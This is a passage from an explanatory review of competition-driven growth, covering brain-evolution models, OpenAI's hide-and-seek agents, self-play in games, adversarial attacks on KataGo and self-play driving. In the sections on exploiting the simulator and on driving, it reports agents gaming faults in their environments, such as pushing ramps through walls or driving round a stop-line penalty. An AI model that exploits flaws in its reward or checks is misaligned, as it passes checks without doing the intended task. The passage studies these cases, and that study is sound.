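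The best mixture for *Homo sapiens* contains no competition between individuals, though such competition can still have an effect in the model. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) reports that conflicts of interest can start arms races in brain size, but that energy costs prevent these races from settling at human-sized brains and bodies.

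In the model, solitary challenges lead to human-sized brains only if skilled people continue to gain from learning more. If the benefit of extra skill runs out quickly, the model produces the smaller brains of earlier species. González-Forero suggests that accumulated culture may have given people more worth learning, but the model does not simulate culture.

### Growth as a by-product of fertility

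The 2018 version of the model calculated only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero added the path to it, starting from ancestors with australopith-like brains and bodies. By changing only the mixture of challenges, the returns to learning and how partners' skills combine, he obtained approximate adult brain and body sizes for seven species, from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo sapiens*. In the *Homo sapiens* run, brains evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

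He then calculated which traits selection acted on. In the model, a female's fertility is proportional to the mass of her ovarian follicles that are almost ready to release an egg, and her chance of survival is fixed. Fitness therefore depends directly only on these follicles. At each step of evolution, the change in brain size is the sum over all ages *j* of

(covariance between brain size and follicles at age *j*) × (direct selection on follicles at age *j*),

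multiplied by a number for the supply of mutations. If every covariance were zero, brains would not evolve.

The covariance between brain size and late follicle count arises as individuals grow up. A mutation that directs more energy to the brain in childhood can give its carrier more skill, and therefore more energy as an adult, some of which goes to follicles. González-Forero found that the two traits increased together under challenging ecological conditions and when learning continued to bring benefits. Direct selection for late follicles therefore also enlarged the brain.

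González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in this model a "spandrel", a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used for a by-product of selection for something else. They cite studies that found overlaps between genes active in the brain and those active in the reproductive organs. But they acknowledge that much of the result follows from the model's assumptions. If survival is fixed and fertility depends only on follicles, no other trait, including skill at finding food, can be under direct selection.

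Total selection, a measure that also counts indirect effects, favoured larger brains early in the expansion and opposed them slightly near the end. In this sense, brains still grew because they helped their owners obtain energy and reproduce. Much of the disagreement with the usual view is therefore about what "selection for brain size" means. The evidence against rivalry comes from which mixtures of challenges give the right sizes. The by-product result is not such evidence, because a contest for food would also affect brain size through energy and growth.

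An earlier analysis of fossil brain and body sizes concluded that direct selection must have enlarged the brain. González-Forero objects that the analysis assumed selection on other traits was irrelevant. His own model shows that brains can expand without direct selection on their size, but he adds that it does not establish why human brains expanded.

### How well the model fits the fossils

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose using models of human brain expansion the way climate scientists use theirs. Researchers would write several hypotheses as models, simulate each one many times, and keep those whose results best match the data. This method, which they call simulation-based inference, needs hundreds of thousands of runs. Each run of the older version of the model took three days, so the method would have taken about 800 years. A run now takes about four minutes. So far, González-Forero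 and Gómez-Robles have compared only this model with the data, and only informally.

The match to adult brain sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because an exhaustive search chose the mixture of challenges that produced those sizes, and the researchers adjusted several other settings by hand until growth from birth to adulthood roughly fitted human data. The paths between species are a better test because the researchers did not tune the model to them, and the results are mixed. The path to *Homo sapiens* matches the fossils fairly well. On the researchers' rough time scale, however, brains reach the size of *Homo heidelbergensis* about 1.1 million years after the origin of *Homo*, while fossils suggest it took more than two million. On the path to *Homo habilis*, brain size swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles.

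The outcome also depends on where evolution starts. Even with the *Homo sapiens* mixture of challenges, brains can shrink to nothing if the ancestors develop small bodies. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of few data on how early humans divided their time between solitary, cooperative and competitive challenges. In their model, earlier species get food mostly by cooperating and later ones mostly alone, which they note seems at odds with observations of chimpanzees.

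### Where rivalry drives growth

| Model | Does rivalry drive a runaway? | What stops growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gavrilets and Vose | Yes, between males, through learned tricks | Cost of a larger brain |
| Markov and Markov, tricks only | Yes, between individuals, though competition between groups limits it | Memory takes too long to fill |
| Markov and Markov, hunting skills only | Yes, but only if groups compete | Same limit, reached at a larger size |
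| Gavrilets | Yes, between groups, in collaborative ability | Cost of the ability |
| McNally and colleagues | In part, when enough partners respond to each other | Unconditional cooperators spread, and networks have a size limit |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues | No, and strong rivalry within groups hinders the take-off | Too little knowledge to fill the brain |
| González-Forero | No, since arms races do not settle at human size | No further genetic change can raise fertility |

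One model without a rivalry-driven runaway reproduces the mass of the human brain. The models in which rivalry drives growth have not been tested this way because none of them predicts a mass. They show that rivalry can start runaway brain growth, but not that the growth would have stopped at 1.3 kilograms.

González-Forero's model includes only a narrow kind of rivalry. All individuals are female, so they do not compete for mates, the kind of competition that drives the explosion in Gavrilets and Vose's model. Survival is fixed, so rivals cannot kill one another, and they compete using the same skills they use to find food. González-Forero acknowledges that he did not model the manipulation of information or the management of relationships, and says that the model produced human-sized brains and bodies without them. This gives reason to doubt that Machiavellian rivalry was necessary, but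 it does not show that rivalry played no part. A more direct test would add competition for mates and deception to a model with the same measured energy requirements, and check whether the arms race then settles at a human size.

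## The hide-and-seek experiment

In the models of human brain growth, a trick or a hunting skill is only a number that adds to its owner's success. Agents in a simulated physical world must discover the skill itself, one movement at a time. A team at OpenAI trained such agents to play hide-and-seek to see which skills competition would produce. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy, five of which involved tools that the agents earned no reward for using.

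### The game and the training

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each game, or episode, has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. Their arena contains three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, two movable ramps, and immovable walls and rooms whose layout changes randomly between episodes. An agent is a sphere that moves by applying a force to itself. It can grab and drag a nearby object in front of it, or lock the object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. Agents receive the positions and velocities of whatever lies in their line of sight within a 135-degree cone, plus readings from 30 range sensors, rather than images.

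An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, seekers cannot move and no agent earns any reward. At each later step, every hider earns 1 point if the whole team is hidden and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them, while seekers receive the opposite reward. Agents that go too far outside an 18-metre square lose 10 points. Agents receive no direct reward for moving boxes or ramps.

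Hiders therefore have to prepare their defences before any reward is available, which is easier to learn if distant rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away counts about 83 per cent as much as an immediate one.

One neural network controlled every agent on both sides, and its input included the agent's role. A second network, used only in training, estimated the expected reward from the state of the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents.

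### Six stages

The table gives the approximate number of episodes before each new behaviour appeared. The first five figures come from Baker and colleagues. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also puts box surfing slightly later than Baker and colleagues do, at almost 390 million episodes.

| Stage | Side that adapts | New behaviour | Total episodes |
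|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From early in training |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers | Move a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | Ride a box to the fort | 380 million |
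| 6. Surf defence | Hiders | Lock every box before building | 458 million |

Once seekers chase well, hiders can no longer stay out of sight by running away, so they benefit from putting solid objects between themselves and the seekers. Chasing then fails against a fort of locked boxes, because seekers cannot unlock them. Seekers can still get in over the top, which gives them a reason to use ramps. Once they do, any unlocked ramp is a danger to the hiders, who learn to drag the ramps away and lock them before building.

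Seekers cannot move a locked ramp, but they can still climb it. The boxes are too tall to climb without one. A seeker brings an unlocked box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. The simulator lets agents apply a force to themselves even when they are off the ground, so the box moves with the seeker on top of it. This strategy, called box surfing, makes every unlocked box a danger to the hiders too, so they respond by locking them all.

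Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. Box surfing took about 270 million more episodes to appear, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages together. It probably took so long because a seeker gains little from carrying out only part of the manoeuvre.

The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. Larger teams also divided the work of building forts, and each hider often brought its own box.

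Like ratings, reward can stay level while both sides improve, so Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. They did not report games between agents from different stages, which would have shown whether later agents beat earlier ones, as a time-shift test does for parasites and hosts. However, the hiders' strategies do build on one another, and hiders at the last stage still build forts and lock ramps.

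### What the sequence depended on

The published results come from three training runs with different random seeds. The standard network had 1.6 million parameters and learned from batches of 64,000 ten-step sequences of play. In a test of different batch sizes, this set-up took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach ramp defence. Halving the batch size barely changed the number of episodes needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, according to OpenAI's post, agents never reached ramp defence in the episodes allowed. Training also stalled at ramp use when the network that estimated rewards could see only what the agents saw.

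The agents reached fewer stages when the world varied less. All six stages appeared with one agent on each side, and even with a fixed set of seven boxes, as long as the walls and starting positions were random. Without interior and exterior walls, the full mix of team sizes and boxes produced four stages. Without walls and with one agent on each side, only two appeared. In some of these settings, hiders ran away holding a box as a movable shield instead of building a fort.

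Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to randomisation, which they think helps agents find the few sequences of actions that earn reward. A random layout might leave a ramp close to a fort, so that a seeker gets over the wall by accident. But removing the walls also leaves hiders with less to build with, so the result does not separate the effect of variety from that of materials.

### Other rules, other tactics

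The researchers also tried a simpler arena, called the quadrant, with one room in a corner, two boxes and one ramp. Agents could not lock the ramp in this version. Their strategies again progressed to ramp defence, but this time hiders pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with the boxes. Sometimes one hider fetched the ramp while another passed the first hider a box.

In another version, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food in the middle of the arena, but only while the whole team was hidden. They learned to build their forts around it. The researchers then made the food vanish when eaten and reappear elsewhere in a central square, so a fort had to enclose the whole square. After about 45 billion steps of training, hiders could enclose a square with sides a fifth as long as the arena's. When the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small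 fort for themselves.

The most surprising result came from a game in which seekers earned points only by collecting food and hiders lost points when seekers collected it. During the preparation phase, while the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and then trapped them there with elongated boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The hiders took about 70 billion steps to learn this strategy.

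The designers had penalised hiders for standing close to the walls after the preparation phase. Without that penalty, hiders learned the trap twice as fast, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long, and hiders used a long box to push the seekers from a distance. Hiders learned to trap the seekers in all three versions, though the details differed.

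### Exploiting the simulator

Agents also won by exploiting faults or gaps in the simulated world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the first versions of the arena had no outer boundary. Hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The designers then added boundary walls and the penalty for leaving the area. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports instead that hiders ran away with a box only in rare cases.

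Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. In the quadrant arena, the designers penalised agents for taking objects outside. Packt Hub reports that seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Box surfing depends on a similar quirk. Baker and colleagues list it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment's design, but they kept it and counted it as the fifth stage. If they had made boxes stay still under an agent's weight, the fifth and sixth stages could not have appeared in this form. Whether box surfing was an invention or an error therefore depended partly on what the designers were willing to accept, which makes it harder to claim that the agents went beyond what the designers specified.

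### Competition against curiosity

Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with another way to learn without designed tasks, in which agents earn reward for exploring. In count-based exploration, an agent earns 0.1/√*N* for reaching a state, where *N* is the number of times it has been there. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. The researchers started the agents and objects in one quarter of the arena so that exploring would bring extra reward.

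The results depended on what counted as a state. When only the boxes' positions on the floor counted, a single agent learned to navigate and move boxes. When the boxes' rotation and velocity also counted, the agent moved them much less. Agents rewarded for novelty in everything they could observe did worse still, probably because almost any small change then counted as new. Random network distillation, which rewards agents for reaching states that a trained network predicts badly, did slightly better than counting when both methods used everything the agents could observe.

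These results support the claim that competition can replace some of a designer's work, because the researchers had to choose the features worth exploring for the curious agents but not for the hide-and-seek agents. However, total movement is a rough measure of meaningful behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge. A hider that locks its boxes may move them less than an agent that pushes them around without purpose. Hide-and-seek also needed careful design, because changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could greatly increase the training required.

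### Whether the skills transferred

Building a fort in hide-and-seek does not show that an agent can build in general, so Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions but no opponent. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents trained by count-based exploration and agents that started from random weights. The agents could keep learning in four of the tasks. In the fifth, a counting task, the researchers froze the network and trained only a small add-on to read the answer from its memory.

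| Task | What the agent must do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order in which to lock four boxes, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
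| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, reached slightly more slowly |

Earlier training gave the hiders no advantage in shelter construction. This is the least encouraging result, because the task most resembles what they had spent hundreds of millions of games doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled with the situations in which they had learned them. On this view, the agents could reuse general features of the network, such as how it represented objects, but not the skill of building.

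The researchers also tested agents from each of the six stages. On the lock-and-return task, performance rose steadily with each stage, and agents from the last stage did 20 per cent better than those from the first. Navigation and memory skills seem to have accumulated, but skill at handling objects did not, since agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the construction tasks as later ones. Agents counted best at the first stage, when they beat all the baselines, and lost the ability as training went on.

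The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the third premise of the case for arms races, that solving new problems builds up general ability. The agents did generalise within the game. Their reward fell only gradually when they faced four to six hiders after training with at most three, or three or four ramps after training with two. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to enable them to solve problems they have never met, and the results of the transfer tests look more like fitting agents to one niche.

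### How open-ended it was

Baker and colleagues write that self-play with simple rules in complex enough worlds "could lead to open-ended growth in complexity". This is a hope about richer worlds than the one they built, whose strategy space they describe as "inherently bounded" and unlikely to go beyond the six stages.

The evidence for growth is that, under a fixed reward, each solution created a new problem, and the last two solutions surprised the game's developers. The reward did not penalize building or climbing, so the race did not stop for the reason that growth in brains or horns stops. Instead, the agents had few moves left. Once hiders have locked every ramp and box, seekers have no object left to use, so the contest is mostly over whether the hiders can finish in time. In the terms of Hughes and colleagues, the agents were at best open-ended up to a time horizon, though Hughes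 and colleagues never measured them against a formal definition.

The variants show how the race might continue. New rules led to new tactics, such as forts around food and traps for seekers, but people had to write those rules. Competition created the intermediate problems within each game but did not extend the game itself. Even within these limits, the process took 458 million episodes of 240 steps each, or about 110 billion steps.

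### Later attempts

Later work has mostly reproduced parts of the sequence. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) isolated the ramp-use stage and trained a single seeker to reach a hider that could not move. The best of five methods scored 99.7 per cent after 25 million steps, roughly a thousandth of the experience agents had before they used ramps in the original experiment. The task was much simpler, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the original training went into reaching the point where ramps were worth using. The result also shows that ramp use can be taught without an arms race once someone has identified it as the skill to teach.

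*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) kept the competition but used a small quadrant arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. It found four stages of strategy, ending with ramp defence, as OpenAI's team had in its quadrant arena.

Some claimed replications of the result are weaker than they look. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) gave agents the ability to fly and trained the hiders through four hand-designed levels of difficulty. Hiders earned reward for blocking a door or window, so fort building no longer emerged from competition alone. In a comparison run without the levels, hiders learned only to run away. There were no ramps, and the researchers counted flying up to a window as equivalent to using one.

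Kamal and colleagues report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps. They compare this with 25 million in the original experiment, but that figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps in total. The two set-ups also differ too much for a fair comparison. In Kamal and colleagues' version, agents found new faults in the simulated physics. Seekers passed through walls after being hit at high speed, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the collision penalty.

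*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) takes the most different approach, starting with a pretrained model instead of learning from nothing. One hider and one seeker took turns in a physics environment, which they saw only through generated first-person images. They acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviewed its failures and wrote down lessons for the next round. Hiders were building shelters from panels by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). When one seeker's jump fell short, it moved the ramp closer and tried again.

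Chi and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a measure of efficiency, because their agents already knew about objects and tools from training on web data. That data may also have included descriptions of the OpenAI experiment, which would make ramps an obvious thing to try. Chi and colleagues compare milestones with the original only up to ramp use, the third of the six stages. None of these later attempts reports a seventh stage, or even box surfing.

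## Self-play in board games, video games and generated worlds

The hide-and-seek agents stopped producing new strategies once they had no objects left to exploit. Self-play continues for longer in games with more levels of skill. Its first big success came in backgammon, about 25 years before the hide-and-seek work.

### Backgammon and chess

Backgammon players roll dice and race their pieces round a board in opposite directions, hitting and blocking each other on the way. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimates who will win from a given position. It played both sides, always choosing the move that led to the position it rated highest. After each move, training shifted its earlier estimates towards the newest one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network started with random weights, so early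 games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games it learned to hit exposed pieces and play safe, and it learned more sophisticated ideas after tens of thousands.

The best network given only the positions of the pieces needed 200,000 games to match Neurogammon, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. It became much stronger than Neurogammon only after he added hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade. A later version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Robertie thought it had found a few strategies better than those of the best human players.

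Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested whether the learning method mattered. They started with a champion network whose weights were all zero and repeatedly played it against a slightly altered copy. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 generations the champion won 40 per cent of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

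The changing opponent did matter. The network learned quickly from a weak fixed opponent but soon had little left to learn from it, and it lost to a strong one too often to learn much at first. In self-play, its chance of winning stayed near a half. Pollack and Blair also credit the dice, which push games into unfamiliar positions and sometimes let the weaker player win.

Chess has no element of chance, so DeepMind's AlphaZero added randomness to its choice of moves. It combined a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and in 2017 it learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

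AlphaZero rediscovered the openings that people play most, but it played two of them, the French and Caro-Kann defences, often for a while and then almost abandoned them. An opening that disappears because the replies to it have improved is evidence of progress, not of a cycle in which old openings keep returning. AlphaZero's rating rose steeply at first and was almost flat by the end of the nine-hour chess run. Its skill did not carry over between games, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each one.

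### Simulated bodies and team games

In 2017 Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated humanoids and many-legged creatures to wrestle, tackle and defend a goal. Early in training the agents earned extra reward for standing and moving, which the researchers phased out until only the result of the match counted. The agents learned to duck, charge and trick an opponent off balance. At least one skill, balance, was useful outside the contest. When the researchers pushed a sumo wrestler with simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training, it stayed upright, while an agent trained only to walk fell over. Agents that trained against one opponent tended to learn strategies that worked only against that opponent, so the researchers trained them against several, including older versions.

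DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents trained in a population of 30, playing in teams of two on maps that changed from game to game. They saw only the screen and the score, and each played about 450,000 games. They beat strong human players on maps that neither side had seen. Two professional game testers then practised against a fixed pair of agents for 12 hours, and by the end they could win about a quarter of their games. The agents' skills worked on new maps and with new teammates, but the agents could not adapt while the humans looked for weaknesses.

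OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five, played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and the rest against past ones. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public. A second program, trained from scratch for two months on the final version of the game, beat the first 98 per cent of the time, so the first had not reached the limit of skill. However, the designers rewarded the program for gold, kills and captured buildings as well as for winning, and allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

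### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. An early attack beats a player who spends everything on the economy, a player who builds early defences beats the attack, and a player who concentrates on the economy outgrows the defender. In plain self-play, an agent trains only against its latest self, so it can easily cycle through these strategies indefinitely. DeepMind found that plain self-play gave its agents high ratings but left them easier to exploit than agents that also faced past opponents.

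Its program AlphaStar therefore trained in a league. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describe its three kinds of agent, which worked together as follows:

1. Every agent starts by imitating human games, with separate agents for each of StarCraft's three races.
2. Main agents play against themselves and against a pool of frozen past players. The league regularly adds copies of them to the pool and never resets them.
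3. Main exploiters play only against current and past main agents, looking for weaknesses. Once they win often enough or run out of time, the league freezes a copy in the pool and returns the exploiter to its starting point.
4. League exploiters play against the whole pool, looking for strategies that nobody in it can handle. They also join the pool, and the league sometimes resets them.
5. The main agents meet the frozen exploiters in the pool and have to learn to beat them.

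Main agents played more often against the past opponents they found hardest to beat. If an agent beat an opponent with probability *x*, its chance of meeting that opponent again was proportional to (1 − *x*)². An agent that beat three past players 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time would give them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it would play about 71 per cent of these games against the third and only 1 per cent against the first. The league is a practical version of the pools of past rivals in the mathematical models.

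AlphaStar, whose final agents played only StarCraft, ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) stresses that it reached this level only by starting from human demonstrations. Imitation gave the agents a varied set of openings that they might never have found by trial and error. The paper also describes a 14-day run of the league in which each agent experienced up to 200 years of play.

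In a later StarCraft league, *TStarBot-X* (2020), one main agent and eight exploiters trained for 57 days and produced 583 frozen players. Each kind of agent kept improving against its own earlier versions. *TStarBot-X* criticises AlphaStar because its main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents as training went on. That could mean the main agents had few weaknesses left, or that the exploiters, which restarted from an imitation-trained agent each time, were too weak to find them.

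### A weak player that beats KataGo

Adam Gleave and colleagues had already trained adversaries that beat Bansal's simulated fighters by behaving strangely rather than by fighting well. Those fighters were not very skilled, so more training might have removed the weakness. The open-source Go program KataGo was a harder test because it had learned by self-play for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor and was far stronger than any person.

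Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary from random weights against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones that searched more deeply. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and it worked mainly when KataGo did not search. The researchers blocked that trick and trained again, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

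The second adversary steered KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The spinning-top model would not predict such a loop so near the top of the game. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

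KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from positions of this kind. The old attack stopped working, but a retrained one succeeded. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns training for nine rounds. The other used a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, instead of KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through local patterns. The table gives the adversaries' win rates. Visits are the positions the defending program examines per move, and KataGo becomes stronger than the best humans at about 64 visits.

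| Defending program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | 100,000 | 17.5 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91 |
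| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | The last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78 |

Some of these rates come from only 40 or 50 games. More search helps the defender, but even 10 million visits did not remove the original weakness.

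The nine-round experiment was a small arms race. Given at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and attackers beat the earlier defenders. This is historical progress in Simione and Nolfi's terms, but the new ring attack shows that there was little global progress. The attack was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the defender, and without exposure to the intermediate versions. People see the ring attacks as small variations on one idea and can teach a novice to defend against them, whereas the defenders seem to have learned each variation separately.

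Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of evaluating positions gives a program no reason to explore its blind spots. They had ruled out KataGo's type of network as the sole cause, although they did not test other training methods. They suggest training against populations of varied opponents or against many more attacks, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Years of self-play made KataGo stronger than any human at normal Go, but an opponent whose otherwise bad moves exploit its blind spots can still beat it without much difficulty.

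### Generating the tasks as well

In self-play, designers set the rules and the arena. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues introduced POET, which changes the arena as well as the agents. It keeps up to 20 obstacle courses, each paired with a simulated two-legged walker. It repeatedly alters courses at random and discards new ones that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers. It also trains each walker on its own course and tries walkers on one another's courses.

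Moving a walker between courses can correct a bad habit. One walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling along on a knee. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand upright, and later moved its descendant back to the flat course, where it walked better than the original. Training directly on POET's hardest courses failed, and so did a hand-made sequence of steadily harder ones. POET eventually ran out of new kinds of obstacle, and each of its walkers was specialized for its own course.

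PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an environment designer alongside the learner. A designer that earns reward whenever the learner fails will build impossible mazes, so PAIRED adds a second learner and rewards the designer for how much the second outscores the first. If both score 0 on an impossible maze or 0.9 on an easy one, the designer earns nothing. If the second scores 0.8 and the first 0.1, the designer earns 0.7. The designer therefore learns to build solvable mazes that the first learner has not mastered.

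The first learner then faced larger, more structured, unfamiliar mazes. On the hardest ones it sometimes reached the goal, while learners trained on random mazes or on mazes designed only to make them fail rarely or never did. In 2021 Minqi Jiang and colleagues obtained better results without a trained designer, by generating mazes at random and training only on those where the learner seemed to have the most left to learn.

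*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced DeepMind's XLand, which varies the landscape, the goals and the other players. An agent may have to hold one object, stand near another or stay out of a rival's sight. Training covered about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks. It ran for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

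The final agents scored above zero on nearly every held-out task that was humanly possible. They could also play hand-written games such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag without further training, and they learned some difficult new tasks quickly when DeepMind trained them further. Their skills transferred much more broadly than those of the agents trained on hide-and-seek. The held-out tasks still used the same physics and the same kinds of objects and goals, so the agents' ability was general within XLand. Rivals were only one source of difficulty, because a generator also chose tasks to suit each agent's level.

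XLand's successor, AdA, learns within a task. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment, remember what happened and do better on the next attempt without any change to its weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with people on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had never seen. Both improved with more attempts, and AdA improved about as fast as the people on most tasks. With more attempts it improved on over 80 per cent of the task set. However, AdA's novelty plateaued, which showed that an agent can stop learning anything new even with 25 billion task variants.

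### Driving

Drivers in traffic gain nothing when others lose, but *TerraZero* (2026) describes self-play as an automatic curriculum because the other drivers improve along with the learner.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained through self-play for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight processors. One network of 6 million parameters controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each agent was rewarded for reaching its destination and penalised for collisions and traffic offences. The weights on these rewards and penalties were chosen at random for each agent and hidden from the others. As a result, some drivers were cautious, some ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic.

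In one test, blocked lanes forced cars on a motorway to merge into a single lane. After 100 million steps of training the cars crashed. After 10 billion they sometimes merged, and after 100 billion they merged reliably. Gigaflow's policy beat the best specialist systems on three outside benchmarks, two of them based on recorded real traffic, although it had trained only on synthetic maps and had never seen human driving. Its scores levelled off on all three, perhaps because they were already near the highest the benchmarks could measure. On one benchmark, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios and blamed none on the policy.

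The policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but the other drivers were copies of itself with settings that favoured safety. The work took place entirely in simulation, and the tests left out the car's cameras and sensors. The skill carried over to other simulators, roads and drivers, but nobody had yet shown that it would work in a real car.

Later results are less favourable. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained self-play drivers for 100 billion steps. The drivers caused almost no collisions among copies of themselves, but about ten times as many among cars that followed a standard rule-based model, and further training did not steadily reduce the gap. On a set of difficult interactions, one such driver scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, but 38.8 when the other cars replayed recorded human driving and could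 not react to it.

Gigaflow had also coped with rule-based cars. It trained for ten times as long, and its drivers had varied preferences, which Distelzweig and colleagues regard as an effective, though compute-intensive, remedy. But all of Gigaflow's road users followed the same type of physics. *SHRED* (October 2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics, rewards and goals, and still uses no human examples.

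In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with much less computing, on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their system scored about 30 on a benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93. Their networks were a tenth of the size and trained on 57 or 630 years of driving, so the result is weak evidence of what longer training would achieve. The paper is more useful as an example of a badly specified penalty. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane that entered the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 violations they examined, the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven round the line.

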